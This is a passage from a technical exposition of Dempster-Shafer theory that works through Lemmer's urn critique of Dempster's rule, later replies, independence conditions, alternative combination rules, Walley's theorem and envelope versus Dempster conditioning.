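Lemmer concludes that the ranges from Dempster's rule cannot be used to estimate expected utility when making decisions. Expected utility weights the value of each outcome by its probability, so it needs probabilities that match how often the outcomes occur.

Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is a b. The ticket is worth $3 on average, but a buyer who relies on the combined belief of 0.477 will value it at $4.77. A buyer who pays $4 a ticket will lose an average of $1 per draw. The same buyer would value a ticket on a at about $2.05 and turn it down at $2.50, although it is also worth $3. The intervals have zero width, so the buyer also sees no sign of uncertainty.

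This argument applies only to combined beliefs that miss the true shares. A single accurate sensor gives valid lower and upper limits on an average payoff, as the jammed scale did. To get valid limits from combined beliefs, users would need to know beforehand that their sources meet the rule's conditions. In the later commentary, Lemmer added that he knew of no decision theory based directly on belief functions. He thought this mattered less for a program that only advises a person than for one that makes choices itself, even minor ones.

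Lemmer argues that Dempster-Shafer theory has probably often been misapplied. He cites Wesley and Hanson's 1982 work on reasoning about images in a computer vision system called VISIONS as an application that uses statistical evidence. He says that a 1981 paper by Garvey and colleagues, whose sample application models a collection of sensors, seems to rely on statistical intuition to interpret its results.

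That charge has less support than the proof, because Lemmer doesn't rework either system's numbers or show that its masses were population shares. His example shows a type of error such systems could make, particularly if their designers took the masses from counts of past readings. A system whose masses describe the evidence about a single object would need a separate analysis.

### Replies and parallel results

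Fagin and Halpern cited Lemmer's paper and eight other works when they remarked that Dempster's way of conditioning gives counterintuitive results in a number of situations. Lemmer's urn example concerns combining two sensors by Dempster's rule, but conditioning is a special case of that rule. Fagin and Halpern thought that the rule fits poorly with belief functions understood as generalised probabilities, and is more appropriate when belief functions represent evidence.

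Smets accepted a similar point in the same collection as Lemmer's commentary. He wrote that if belief and plausibility are limits on an unknown probability, then using Dempster's rule to update them is "essentially ad hoc, even though natural". Because of such difficulties, Lemmer argued against applying the rule to populations, while Smets argued against treating belief as a limit on a probability.

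Others found related failures without citing Lemmer. Laskey analysed one of Shafer's standard examples in *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013), which dates from the late 1980s. A spy who has tried to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn sends a coded message. She picks one of two codes at random, the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The message BANANA arrives, which means "I could not find out" in the first code and "no attack" in the second. Shafer's method gives "no attack" a belief of 2/3, the probability of the second code.

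Laskey shows that the frequency depends on how often the spy learns each thing, which this calculation leaves out. Suppose that, over 330 missions, she learns that there will be no attack 30 times and learns nothing 300 times. When she has learned nothing, she sends BANANA if she is using the first code, which happens on average on 100 of the 300 missions. When she has learned that there will be no attack, she sends it if she is using the second code, on average on 20 of the 30. BANANA therefore means "no attack" on only 20 of the 120 missions when it arrives. If the enemy attacks on the other 100 mornings, only 1/6 of the mornings with a BANANA message pass without an attack, far below the supposed lower limit of 2/3.

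This failure involves only one source, but it doesn't contradict the proof for a single accurate sensor. That proof applies only when the masses are shares of the same population whose true labels they bound. The spy's masses are the probabilities of the codes over all missions, but the question is about only the missions on which BANANA arrived.

Kłopotek and Matuszewski came closer to Lemmer's result in *Evidence Against Evidence Theory (?!)* (2017, written in the 1990s). They considered two experts who may fail to give an answer but never give a wrong one, and whose answers are independent given the true label. They derived the masses from pooling the experts' answers on each object and showed that these generally differ from those Dempster's rule gives.

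For example, suppose an urn holds 70 a balls and 30 b balls, and two observers each recognise 90% of the balls of either kind and give no reading for the rest. Pooling their readings identifies 99% of the balls on average and puts the share of a between 0.693 and 0.703. Dempster's rule puts it between 0.793 and 0.808. The rule's share of a was too low for Lemmer's urn but is too high here, because the rule favours the label that is more common in both mass functions.

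Kłopotek and Matuszewski also claimed that if two belief functions are statistically independent under Shafer's frequency reading, at least one must be uninformative. The urn with 25 balls of each combination of weight and colour is a counterexample.

One reply came from the group whose work Lemmer had criticised, including Lowrance, who had co-written the 1981 sensor paper. *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat, 1992) interpreted the approach in terms of classical probability, with intervals of possible values to represent ignorance. A probabilistic foundation makes the conditions for using the rule easier to state, but anyone who reads the resulting intervals as limits on frequencies still has to explain why the interval for *a* in the urn example is a single, incorrect value.

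Other researchers have kept belief functions but given up Dempster's rule. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015), for example, derives Dempster's formula for conditioning without using the rule.

In *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010), Shafer defends the rule, basing it on judgements that learning one thing is irrelevant to certain bets on another. He writes that it is easy to construct examples in which these judgements are reasonable, and others in which they are "unreasonable or clearly wrong". He recommends that people who use the theory systematically examine whether the judgements are reasonable in their own applications.

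## The independence that Dempster's rule requires

Dempster's rule assumes independent sources, but two sensors that examine the same ball can be independent in two different senses. Their labels are unconditionally independent if, for every pair of labels B and C,

share of balls with labels B and C = m₁(B) · m₂(C)

across the whole population. They are independent given the true label if the same kind of product holds among the a balls alone, among the b balls alone, and so on.

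Lemmer's scale and camera are independent given the true label, because all balls with the same true label get the same pair of readings. They are dependent across the whole urn, since no ball is both light and blue.

The two observers who each recognise 90% of the balls in an urn of 70 a and 30 b are also independent given the true label but dependent across the urn. The first observer labels 63 balls a and the second labels 27 balls b. If they were independent across the urn, about 17 balls would get a from the first and b from the second. No ball does, because neither observer makes mistakes.

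Dempster's rule multiplies shares of the whole population, which is correct only if the two instruments' labels are unconditionally independent. Checking that the instruments have separate faults tests a different condition, whether their labels are independent given the true label.

### Why independent, accurate sensors never conflict

If two accurate sensors are unconditionally independent, their conflict κ must be 0. κ is the sum of the products m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs of labels B and C, one from each sensor, that have no answer in common. No ball can carry both labels of such a pair, because its true answer would have to lie in both. Independence makes the share of balls that carry both equal to m₁(B) · m₂(C), so each of these products is 0.

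With no conflict, the rule does no rescaling, so its mass on a set A equals the share of balls whose two labels have A as their intersection. That intersection always contains the true label, so the combined masses are the label shares of a single accurate sensor, and the proof for a single sensor applies. Accuracy and unconditional independence together are therefore enough for the combined belief and plausibility to bound the true shares.

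If the conflict is above 0, either the labels are dependent or at least one of them is wrong, and the mass functions alone don't show which.

Dempster's rule can still give the right answer when there is conflict. Suppose an urn holds 50 balls labeled a and 50 labeled b, and two perfect sensors each report the true label of every ball. The conflict is 0.5, but the rule still gives both labels their correct share of 0.5, because rescaling affects them equally. If the urn instead holds 70 balls labeled a and 30 labeled b, the rule gives label a a share of 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.84, when the correct share is 0.7.

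### An urn with colours and sizes

Zero conflict doesn't prove independence either. Suppose the balls are red or blue and large or small, and the frame lists the four combinations. A camera reports only the colour and a sieve reports only the size. Each colour label overlaps each size label, so the conflict is 0 whatever the urn contains.

The two urns below both have 60% red balls and 50% large ones, so each sensor has the same mass function in both:

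| Kind of ball | Share in urn 1 | Share in urn 2 | Dempster's rule, either urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, large | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| red, small | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| blue, large | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| blue, small | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In urn 1, colour and size are independent, and the rule gives every share correctly. In urn 2, most red balls are large and all blue balls are small, so each of the rule's four figures is off by 0.2. Among urns of 100 balls with 60 red and 50 large, the number of balls that are both red and large can be anything from 10 to 50. The rule is right for only one of these 41 possible urns.

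Someone who checks independence by recording both readings on every ball can count the combinations directly and does not need Dempster's rule. The rule saves work when there is another reason to expect independence, such as a factory that paints balls without regard to their size. It also saves work when a small sample with both readings supports the assumption and each reading has been recorded separately on many more balls.

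### Can two independent sensors both be informative?

Kłopotek and Matuszewski support their claim that one of two independent belief functions must be uninformative with a table of 20 objects. Each object has a hidden true label (d₁, d₂ or d₃) and two measured values, A and B. The label that a measured value gives is the set of all true labels that occur with that value in the table. Each row below stands for four objects, one with each of the values b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄:

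| Value of A | True label | Label from A | Label from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | d₁ | {d₁} | {d₁, d₂, d₃} |
| a₂ | d₂ | {d₂, d₃} | {d₁, d₂, d₃} |
| a₂ | d₃ | {d₂, d₃} | {d₁, d₂, d₃} |
| a₃ | d₃ | {d₃} | {d₁, d₂, d₃} |
| a₄ | d₁ | {d₁} | {d₁, d₂, d₃} |

A and B are independent, and Dempster's rule gives the correct combination. But B's belief function is vacuous, so combining it with A's changes nothing. Kłopotek and Matuszewski assert that this will always happen, and Kłopotek repeats the claim in *Mathematical Theory of Evidence Versus Evidence* (2018).

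Their B is uninformative because it is unrelated to the true label, but B can be independent of A and still be related to it. Urn 1 and the earlier urn with 25 balls of each combination are counterexamples to the claim as worded.

The paper's 20 objects also contain a counterexample. B can be replaced with a measurement that takes the value 1 on two of the four objects with each of the values a₁, a₃ and a₄, and on all four objects that have both a₂ and d₃. It takes the value 2 on the other ten. Half of the objects with each value of A then have the value 1, so the new measurement is independent of A. No d₂ object has the value 1, so that value gives the label {d₁, d₃}, with mass 0.5. Dempster's rule then raises the belief in d₃ from 0.2 to 0.4, which is the true share of d₃ objects.

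These two measurements are unconditionally independent but not independent given the true label. Among the d₃ objects, the new measurement is 1 for all of those with a₂ but only half of those with a₃. Neither kind of independence implies the other.

A narrower version of the claim is true. Suppose an accurate sensor's labels include {a}, {b} and {c}, so that it sometimes identifies the answer exactly. Every label of an independent accurate sensor must then overlap all three sets. The only such label is the whole frame, {a, b, c}, so the second sensor is uninformative.

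### What Dempster, Shafer and Voorbraak required

Dempster's formal condition is ordinary statistical independence between two probability spaces. For an urn, this means drawing a ball and weighing it, putting it back, then drawing again and photographing the second ball. Lemmer's urn gives 10,000 possible ordered pairs of balls. In 1,800 of them the first ball is light and the second red, and in 1,200 the first is light and the second blue. Discarding those 1,200 leaves 8,800 pairs, and 1,800 / 8,800 gives the rule's value of 0.205 for a. This answers Lemmer's question about what operation on the balls the rule models. The rule's figures are correct frequencies for pairs of balls, but it treats each pair as if it were one ball.

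Dempster admitted that independence between real sources is harder to describe than to define mathematically. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, cites Dempster's remark that the opinions of people with "overlapping experiences" are not independent. Denœux takes this to mean, in general, that no elementary piece of evidence should be counted twice. Random samples that don't overlap meet this requirement.

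Shafer's 1976 book dropped the underlying probability space. As Cattaneo points out in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, this made the independence assumption even more problematic. Shafer later gave a two-part condition in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*. The probabilities behind the two belief functions must be independent, and there must be no systematic bias in how the two items of evidence interact. These probabilities usually concern the reliability of the evidence, such as how often a certain kind of witness tells the truth. Shafer explains the condition with the example of randomly coded messages.

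Shafer treats a random draw differently when it helps determine the true answer. He writes that "we cannot randomly determine the same θ twice", where θ is the true answer, and that the rule is inappropriate if more than one of the belief functions comes from such a draw. The belief functions from the scale and the camera both do, since drawing a ball fixes its weight, colour and true label together. Shafer's condition therefore excludes Lemmer's example, and Shafer and Lemmer agree on this case. The condition also excludes urn 1, where the rule gives the right shares, so it is too strict as a test of whether the numbers match frequencies.

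In *On the justification of Dempster's rule of combination* (1991), Voorbraak found existing statements of the rule's requirements unclear. He clarified the requirements using Shafer's coded messages and concluded that the rule's range of application is rather limited.

### The classical-probability defence

Ruspini and colleagues hold that the rule is a theorem of ordinary probability under stated conditions. A manuscript version of their argument appears in *Advanced Methods of Approximate Reasoning* (Ruspini, 1990). The argument involves two observers, each of whom sometimes obtains a certain kind of evidence, E₁ for the first and E₂ for the second. Whenever an observer has evidence, there is a strongest proposition that the observer can prove. The mass m₁(B) is the frequency with which B is the first observer's strongest provable proposition, among the cases where E₁ is present.

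Their condition concerns how often the two observers reach particular conclusions in the same case. If B and C are compatible, the probability that one observer proves B and the other proves C must be the product of the separate probabilities. If B and C contradict each other, it must be 0. Ordinary conditioning on E₁ and E₂ then gives Dempster's rule, including the rescaling, because

P(E₁ and E₂) = (1 − κ) · P(E₁) · P(E₂)

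If both sensors read every ball, all three probabilities are 1 and κ must be 0. For a full count of an urn, the condition therefore requires zero conflict, which Lemmer's sensors do not satisfy.

If the sensors read only some of the balls, the condition can hold even when there is conflict. Suppose that, out of 100 balls, a scale identifies 30 a balls and 10 b balls and gives no reading for the rest. A camera also identifies 30 a balls and 10 b balls, and both sensors identify 9 of the same a balls and 1 of the same b balls. These overlaps match the products 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The share of a among the 40 balls each sensor identifies is 0.75. Combining these two shares by Dempster's rule gives a conflict of 0.375 and a combined share of 0.9 for a, which is exactly the share of a among the 10 balls that both sensors identify.

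The overlap in this example is unusually small, however. Of the 100 balls, at most 81 can be a. If the sensors were independent given the true label, they would both identify at least 900 / 81, or about 11, of the a balls. Shafer raises this problem with two witnesses, Betty and Sally, who both report that a tree fell on a car. Whether Betty is reliable and reports this depends on whether the tree fell, and the same is true of Sally. Shafer sees little reason to assume that these two events are independent. He also argues that there is often no evidence for the extra probabilities in the model, and that if there were, one could directly calculate the probability that the tree fell.

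The 1990 manuscript accepts that misusing the rule produces errors, and warns against using it to combine partial information about the same probability distribution. The scale and the camera both give partial information about the distribution of labels in one urn, so the warning applies to them.

The manuscript also reinterprets a well-known objection by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, in which two experts disagree almost completely and the rule gives an answer that both consider very unlikely. In the manuscript's example, there are 199 berries, of which 99 are red, small and good, 99 are blue, large and bad-tasting, and one is red, large and poisonous. An expert who knows only that a berry is large assigns probability 0.01 to "poisonous" and 0.99 to "bad-tasting". Another who knows only that it is red assigns 0.01 to "poisonous" and 0.99 to "good". The rule discards 99.99% of the product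 mass and leaves "poisonous" as the only possibility, which is correct because the only large red berry is poisonous.

That success is fragile, because adding one red, large berry that is good to eat makes the rule give "poisonous" a probability of only about 0.01, although one of the two red, large berries is poisonous. The manuscript advises against using the rule when the rescaling is this large.

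### Rules for dependent sources

If nobody knows how two sources depend on each other, many joint distributions may fit their separate mass functions. Several researchers have proposed rules for choosing one combined belief function anyway.

Cattaneo, building on work by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, considers every table of joint masses whose row totals equal m₁ and whose column totals equal m₂. Dempster's rule uses the table of products. Cattaneo instead chooses a table with the smallest possible conflict and, if there are several, the one that leaves the combined masses on the largest sets, measured by the average of log₂ of each set's size. He proves that the smallest possible conflict is

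the largest value of Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A) over all sets A

Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A) is never above 0 for two accurate sensors, because the true share of A is at least Bel₁(A) and at most Pl₂(A). This difference also gives a stricter test than Dempster's κ. If one sensor gives A a belief of 0.5 and the other gives it a plausibility of 0.4, at least 10% of the balls carry contradictory labels, so at least one sensor has made mistakes.

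Cattaneo's rule gives the correct answer for Lemmer's urn. The only table without conflict assigns 0 to "light and blue", so the other entries must be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the true shares of a, b and c. The rule also leaves any mass function unchanged when combining it with itself. For the two observers who recognise 90% of the balls, it puts the share of a between 0.63 and 0.73, which includes the true share of 0.7, unlike the range from Dempster's rule.

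This rule doesn't solve the problem of the coloured and sized balls. Every possible table has zero conflict and puts all its mass on single answers, so the rule can't choose between them. Cattaneo suggests breaking such ties by taking either the centre of the set of tables or the table closest to Dempster's. Both give 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 again, which is wrong for urn 2. Combining three sources in a different order can also change the result. Cattaneo shows that no rule of this kind can both avoid this and leave a mass function unchanged when combining it with itself.

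Denœux gets both properties with a rule from outside this family, the "cautious rule." It requires each mass function to put some mass on the whole frame, and it breaks each function down into simple pieces. Each piece has a weight w for one set A. In the basic case, the piece puts 1 − w on A and w on the whole frame, so a smaller weight means stronger support. For each set, Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' weights, while the cautious rule takes the smaller one. If two doctors each support "hepatitis or cirrhosis" with strength 0.6, both weights are 0.4. Dempster's rule multiplies them to get 0.16, which raises the support to 0.84. The cautious rule keeps the support at 0.6, which makes sense if both doctors relied on the same test.

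The cautious rule prevents double counting only when both sources give weight to the same set. The scale's labels are {a} and {b, c}, while the camera's are {a, b} and {c}, so they have no set in common. If each sensor fails to read a random 1% of the balls, the rescaled cautious rule gives exactly the same result as Dempster's rule. Both rules put the share of a between 0.203 and 0.210, although the true share is 0.3.

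## Combining evidence about one ball and combining population frequencies

The rules for dependent sources offer other ways to merge two mass functions. In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) instead asked what the two mass functions describe. They argued that a belief function can be a generalised probability, which sets lower limits on the probabilities of events, as the jammed scale's mass function did for the shares in the urn. Or it can represent evidence, which maps prior probabilities (held before an observation) to posterior probabilities (held after it).

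Someone who learns something new should update a generalised probability, for example by the envelope conditioning Fagin and Halpern proposed, and use Dempster's rule only to combine evidence. Halpern and Fagin thought the theory's well-known anomalies came from confusing belief functions as generalised probabilities with belief functions as representations of evidence.

*Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) makes a similar distinction while defending the theory. A belief-function argument uses a probability model for the evidence about a question, while a Bayesian argument uses a probability model for the answer. For a ball from the urn, a model of the evidence describes how often a scale misreads light and heavy balls, and a model of the answer describes how many balls are a, b and c. Lemmer's masses are proportions of the balls in the urn, so they belong to the model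 of the answer.

### Counting the urn twice

Suppose two people each correctly count the balls in the urn, 30 a, 30 b and 40 c. Each count is a mass function with 0.3 on {a}, 0.3 on {b} and 0.4 on {c}. The second count gives no new information, so combining the two should leave the shares unchanged. Dempster's rule multiplies them and gets 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16. Dividing by their total, 0.34, gives about 0.265, 0.265 and 0.471. With ten correct counts, the rule would give c a share of about 0.90.

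Lemmer's two sensors give coarser descriptions of the urn, but the arithmetic is the same. For any single answer, Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities from the two sources and then rescales. The scale gives plausibilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 to a, b and c, and the camera gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying and rescaling these gives Lemmer's incorrect shares again.

Bayes' rule also multiplies and rescales, but it multiplies a prior by a likelihood, the probability of the observation if a given answer is correct. To get Lemmer's figures from Bayes' rule, one would have to start with three equally likely answers and then make two observations, one 7/3 times as probable for a heavy ball as for a light one, and the other 1.5 times as probable for a red ball as for a blue one. Nobody has made either observation. The numbers 0.7 and 0.6 only mean that most balls are heavy and most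 are red, and b gains because it is both heavy and red.

If the accurate scale reads "heavy" and the accurate camera reads "red" for the same ball, the first reading puts mass 1 on {b, c} and the second puts mass 1 on {a, b}. Dempster's rule then correctly puts mass 1 on {b}. So the rule works if we combine the readings for each ball and then count the balls, but fails if we count each sensor's readings first and then combine the totals.

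### A noisy report about one ball

The rule also works when the evidence is uncertain, as long as the combination includes a description of the population only once. Suppose a scale reports "heavy" for 10% of the a balls and 90% of the b and c balls. It then reports "heavy" for 3 a, 27 b and 36 c balls in the urn, or 66 in all. The shares of a, b and c among these are 0.045, 0.409 and 0.545.

To get these shares from Dempster's rule, we need a mass function for the report. "Heavy" is nine times as probable for a b or c ball as for an a ball, so the plausibility of a should be one ninth of the plausibility of b or c. Putting mass 8/9 on {b, c} and 1/9 on the whole frame achieves this, with plausibilities of 1/9, 1 and 1. The other mass function is the urn's true shares:

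| True label | Share of the urn | Plausibility given "heavy" | Product | After rescaling | Count among the 66 balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 1/9 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 3 |
| b | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.409 | 27 |
| c | 0.4 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.545 | 36 |

The rule's output matches the counts exactly. The conflict of 0.3 × 8/9, or about 0.27, arises because the evidence counts against *a* while the population contains *a* balls, so here it isn't a warning. The rescaling does the same job as the division in Bayes' rule.

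The match is an instance of a general result by Halpern and Fagin, which Halpern and Pucella restate in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*. They represent an observation by giving each answer a weight equal to its likelihood divided by the sum of all the answers' likelihoods. If a joint probability distribution over answers and observations has these likelihoods, combining the prior and the weights by Dempster's rule gives the same posterior as Bayes' rule. The result also holds for the 8/9 and 1/9 masses, because only the ratios between the plausibilities of single answers affect the posterior.

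A second instrument's reports can be added if its errors are independent of the first one's among balls with the same true label. Suppose a camera reports "red" for 90% of red balls and 10% of blue ones. Of 1,000 balls in the same proportions, about 27 a, 243 b and 36 c balls will be reported as both "heavy" and "red". Dempster's rule, applied to the urn's shares and both reports, gives the same shares as these counts: 0.088, 0.794 and 0.118. Independence given the true label is enough here because the rule multiplies likelihoods, whereas in Lemmer's calculation it multiplies population shares.

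The match also depends on knowing the urn's exact shares. Suppose we have only the jammed scale's mass function, with 0.2 on {a}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.3 on the frame. These masses allow between 20 and 50 a balls in the urn. Combining them with the cheap scale's report of "heavy" gives a belief of 0.027 and a plausibility of 0.068 for a. But if the urn holds 50 a balls, the cheap scale reports "heavy" for 5 of them and for 45 of the other balls, so the share of a among the balls reported "heavy" is 0.1. This is above the plausibility of 0.068, although each mass function is right for its own purpose. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution that the jammed scale allows gives the correct limits, 0.027 and 0.1.

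### The same report without a prior

If nobody knows anything about the urn, the report "heavy" gives {b, c} a belief of 8/9, or about 0.89, and a plausibility of 1. This does not imply that at least 89% of the balls with this report are b or c.

If an urn holds 90 a balls and 10 b balls, the cheap scale reports "heavy" for 9 of each, so only half of the balls with that report are b or c. With 99 a balls and 1 b ball, the expected numbers are 9.9 and 0.9, and the share falls to about 8%. The belief of 8/9 is a valid lower limit only if b and c make up at least 8/17 of the urn, or about 47%, which the scale's report does not guarantee.

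*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014) makes the same point with a coin that is either fair or double-headed. Twenty heads in a row are strong evidence for the double-headed coin, with a weight above 0.999999. But suppose the coin came from a barrel with a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin. If someone tossed every coin in the barrel 20 times, about 954 of the fair ones would land heads every time, so the double-headed coin would be one of about 955 with that record. Without a prior, the posterior probability that the coin is double-headed could be anything from 0 to 1, however many heads appear.

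The belief of 8/9 can be read as a frequency in another way. In any urn, the cheap scale classifies 90% of the balls correctly as light or heavy. In the urn with 90 a balls, it correctly classifies 81 a balls and 9 b balls. Encoding "light" in the same way puts mass 8/9 on {a}, so each report gets a belief of 8/9, slightly below the 90% of all reports that are correct. The belief is therefore a lower bound on how often the scale is right over all draws, but not on how often it is right when it reads "heavy", which is what someone holding such a ball wants to know.

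The scale's error rates don't even determine one belief function. All three encodings below keep the ratio of 1 to 9 to 9 between the plausibilities of a, b and c:

| Masses for the report "heavy" | Belief in {b, c} |
|---|---|
| 8/9 on {b, c}, 1/9 on the frame | 0.889 |
| 0.9 on {b, c}, 0.1 on {a} | 0.900 |
| 1/19 on {a}, 9/19 on {b}, 9/19 on {c} | 0.947 |

Each encoding gives the correct posterior when the prior is the urn's true proportions. Without a prior, the belief depends on which encoding the user picked.

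Halpern and Pucella use the last encoding, which depends on how finely the frame divides the answers. On a frame with just "light" and "heavy", the weight of "heavy" would be 0.9 instead of 0.947. This can cause errors when someone adds up the weights for a set and combines the total with a prior for the whole set. For example, heavy balls make up 0.7 of the urn, and combining 0.7 with 0.947 gives 0.977, but 63 of the 66 balls with the report are heavy, a share of 0.955.

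Halpern and Pucella found this problem in their own earlier approach. In their example, someone tosses either Bob's fair coin or Alice's coin, which is either double-headed or lands heads 3/4 of the time. The toss comes up heads. If the prior for Alice's coin is 0.01, adding the weights for her two possible coins gives a posterior of 0.034, but the true posterior must be between 0.015 and 0.020. They recommend calculating a separate weight for each of her possible coins and keeping the range.

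*Likelihood-based belief function* (Denœux, 2022) gives a reason to choose the first encoding in the table. Denœux starts from the likelihood principle, which holds that an observation's likelihoods contain all the information it provides about the answer. To agree with Bayes' rule, a belief function must then give single answers plausibilities proportional to their likelihoods. Among the belief functions that do this, he picks the least informative one. Its largest plausibility is 1, and it is "consonant", meaning that its focal sets are nested, each containing the next.

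Denœux also reports an objection by Peter Walley and Serafín Moral that someone who treats these plausibilities as upper probabilities may accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. Denœux replies that he doesn't interpret plausibilities as betting prices. This answers the objection but gives up the reading of plausibility as an upper limit on a probability, and a frequency interpretation needs that reading.

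### Walley's theorem

The statistician Walley had already asked, in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* (1987), which encodings of statistical evidence work with Dempster's rule. He considered two requirements. Encoding independent observations separately and then combining them should give the same result as encoding them together, and combining an encoded observation with an encoded prior should agree with Bayes' rule.

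Giang and Shenoy (2012), in *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions*, set out the theorem in terms of commonality. The commonality of a set A is the total mass of the focal sets that contain A. For a single answer, it equals the plausibility. The frame has N answers, θ₁ to θ_N. An observation has a list of likelihoods τ = (τ₁, …, τ_N), one for each answer, and a prior is a list of probabilities ρ = (ρ₁, …, ρ_N). Q(·, τ) is the function that encodes the observation, and R(·, ρ) is the one that encodes the prior. The conditions, with Walley's numbering, are:

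- **A1 and A3:** Q(·, τ) and R(·, ρ) are commonality functions on the frame.
- **A2:** Q(·, τ) ⊕ Q(·, σ) = Q(·, τσ) for any two lists of likelihoods τ and σ whose entry-by-entry product τσ is also an allowed list. This is the requirement about independent observations.
- **A4:** R(·, ρ) ⊕ Q(·, τ) = R(·, τ∘ρ), where τ∘ρ is the posterior from Bayes' rule, as long as ρⱼτⱼ is positive for at least one answer.
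- **A7:** Q(·, τ) = Q(·, cτ) for 0 < c < 1, so only the ratios between likelihoods matter.
- **A8:** Q(·, **1**) ⊕ Q(·, τ) = Q(·, τ), where **1** is a list of ones. An observation that is certain under every answer changes nothing.
- **A9:** Suppose that replacing the likelihoods outside a set B with 0 produces another allowed list. The new commonalities are then proportional to the old ones for sets inside B, and 0 for other sets.

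Leave A2 aside for the moment. The other conditions, together with some technical ones, hold if and only if there are a number λ > 0 and a division of the frame into blocks A₁, …, A_s such that, for all allowed priors and likelihoods,

R({θᵢ}, ρ) = ρᵢ^λ / (the sum of ρⱼ^λ over all answers)

Q(A, τ) = k × (the smallest τᵢ^λ among the answers in A), if A lies inside one block

Q(A, τ) = 0, if A includes answers from more than one block

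The empty set has commonality 1. The constant k is 1 divided by the sum, over the blocks, of the largest τᵢ^λ in each block. Giang and Shenoy call such a Q "partially consonant", because every focal set lies inside one block and the focal sets within a block are nested.

The three encodings of "heavy" in the table are cases of this formula with λ = 1. The first has one block, {a, b, c}. The second has the blocks {a} and {b, c}, and the third has a separate block for each answer.

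A2 is much stricter. It holds only if every block has one member (s = N), so the encoding of every observation must be an ordinary probability distribution, as in the third row of the table.

The cheap scale shows how A2 fails with a single block. Suppose someone weighs the same ball twice, with independent errors, and the scale reads "heavy" and then "light". The probability of this pair of readings is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for an a ball and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a b or c ball. Because these probabilities are equal, encoding the readings together gives the vacuous belief function. Encoding them separately and applying Dempster's rule instead puts 8/17 on {a}, 8/17 on {b, c} and only 1/17 on the frame.

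With one block per answer, both routes give 1/3 to each of a, b and c. But this encoding also gives 1/3 to each answer after a reading that is equally probable for all three. It therefore cannot represent the vacuous belief function, or the distinction between ignorance and equal probabilities that attracted Gordon and Shortliffe to the theory.

The frequency reading also depends on λ. If λ = 2, the formula for R encodes the urn's shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 as 0.265, 0.265 and 0.471, the same figures that came from counting the urn twice. A4 still holds, because the formula squares and rescales the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior. An encoding can therefore agree with Bayes' rule in Walley's sense and still give the wrong value for every frequency. Only λ = 1 gives an output that can be compared directly with a count of balls. Walley left the choice of λ open, suggesting that it might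 reflect the evidence behind the statistical model.

Walley concluded that Dempster's rule is "not generally suitable" for combining independent observations, or for combining prior beliefs with observations. The rule still gave exact frequencies in the noisy-report example because that example used an exact prior and likelihoods with λ = 1, a case the theorem allows. According to Giang and Shenoy, Walley considered the conditions for agreement with Bayes' rule too restrictive, and noted that Dempster's rule isn't the only rule with the desirable properties.

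Shafer had faced the same conflict over independent observations. His 1976 book used consonant belief functions for statistical evidence, but he later gave them up because Dempster's rule doesn't preserve their nested form. Walley kept partially consonant functions and proposed a different rule that satisfies all the conditions, including A2. For a set A, it multiplies the two sources' commonalities for each answer in A, takes the smallest product and rescales. If either source gives A a commonality of 0, so does the rule. For the readings "heavy" and "light", every product is 1/9, so the rule returns the vacuous belief function, as it should. Denœux, who discusses a similar rule from possibility theory, concedes that nobody has yet "convincingly explained" why Dempster's rule fails here.

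Cinicioglu and Shenoy (2006), in *On Walley's Combination Rule for Statistical Evidence*, found that Dempster's rule and Walley's rule give the same probability distribution if one divides each answer's plausibility by the sum of all the answers' plausibilities. For "heavy" and "light", Dempster's rule gives each answer a plausibility of 9/17 and Walley's gives each a plausibility of 1, and both become 1/3 after the division. Someone who knows the urn's exact shares therefore gets the same posterior whichever rule they use to combine the readings. Here the posterior is again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which is the correct share of each label among balls that the scale calls heavy once and light once.

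## Conditioning belief functions and conditional frequencies

The cheap scale's report left the true label uncertain. An observer may instead learn for certain that a drawn ball's true label is in some subset B of the frame. For example, if the ball is red, its true label is a or b. Among the red balls in the 100-ball urn, the share with true label a is 0.5.

Suppose the observer has only the working scale's mass function, which puts 0.3 on {a} and 0.7 on {b, c}. Dempster conditioning intersects each label with {a, b}. This leaves {a} unchanged and turns {b, c} into {b}, so the belief and plausibility of a are both exactly 0.3. The calculation treats all 70 heavy balls as b balls, although 40 of them are blue. Dempster conditioning can therefore miss the true share even when a single accurate sensor supplies the masses.

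Fagin and Halpern proposed envelope conditioning as a replacement. It takes the lowest and highest conditional frequencies across all urns that fit the scale's counts. Each of these urns has 30 a balls and from 0 to 70 b balls, so the true share of a among the red balls lies between 30/100 = 0.3 and 30/30 = 1.

### The two formulas

For an event A, Dempster conditioning on B gives

Bel(A ‖ B) = [Bel(A ∪ not B) − Bel(not B)] / [1 − Bel(not B)]

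Pl(A ‖ B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B)

Envelope conditioning, written with a single bar, gives

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(B ∩ not A)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / [Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(B ∩ not A)]

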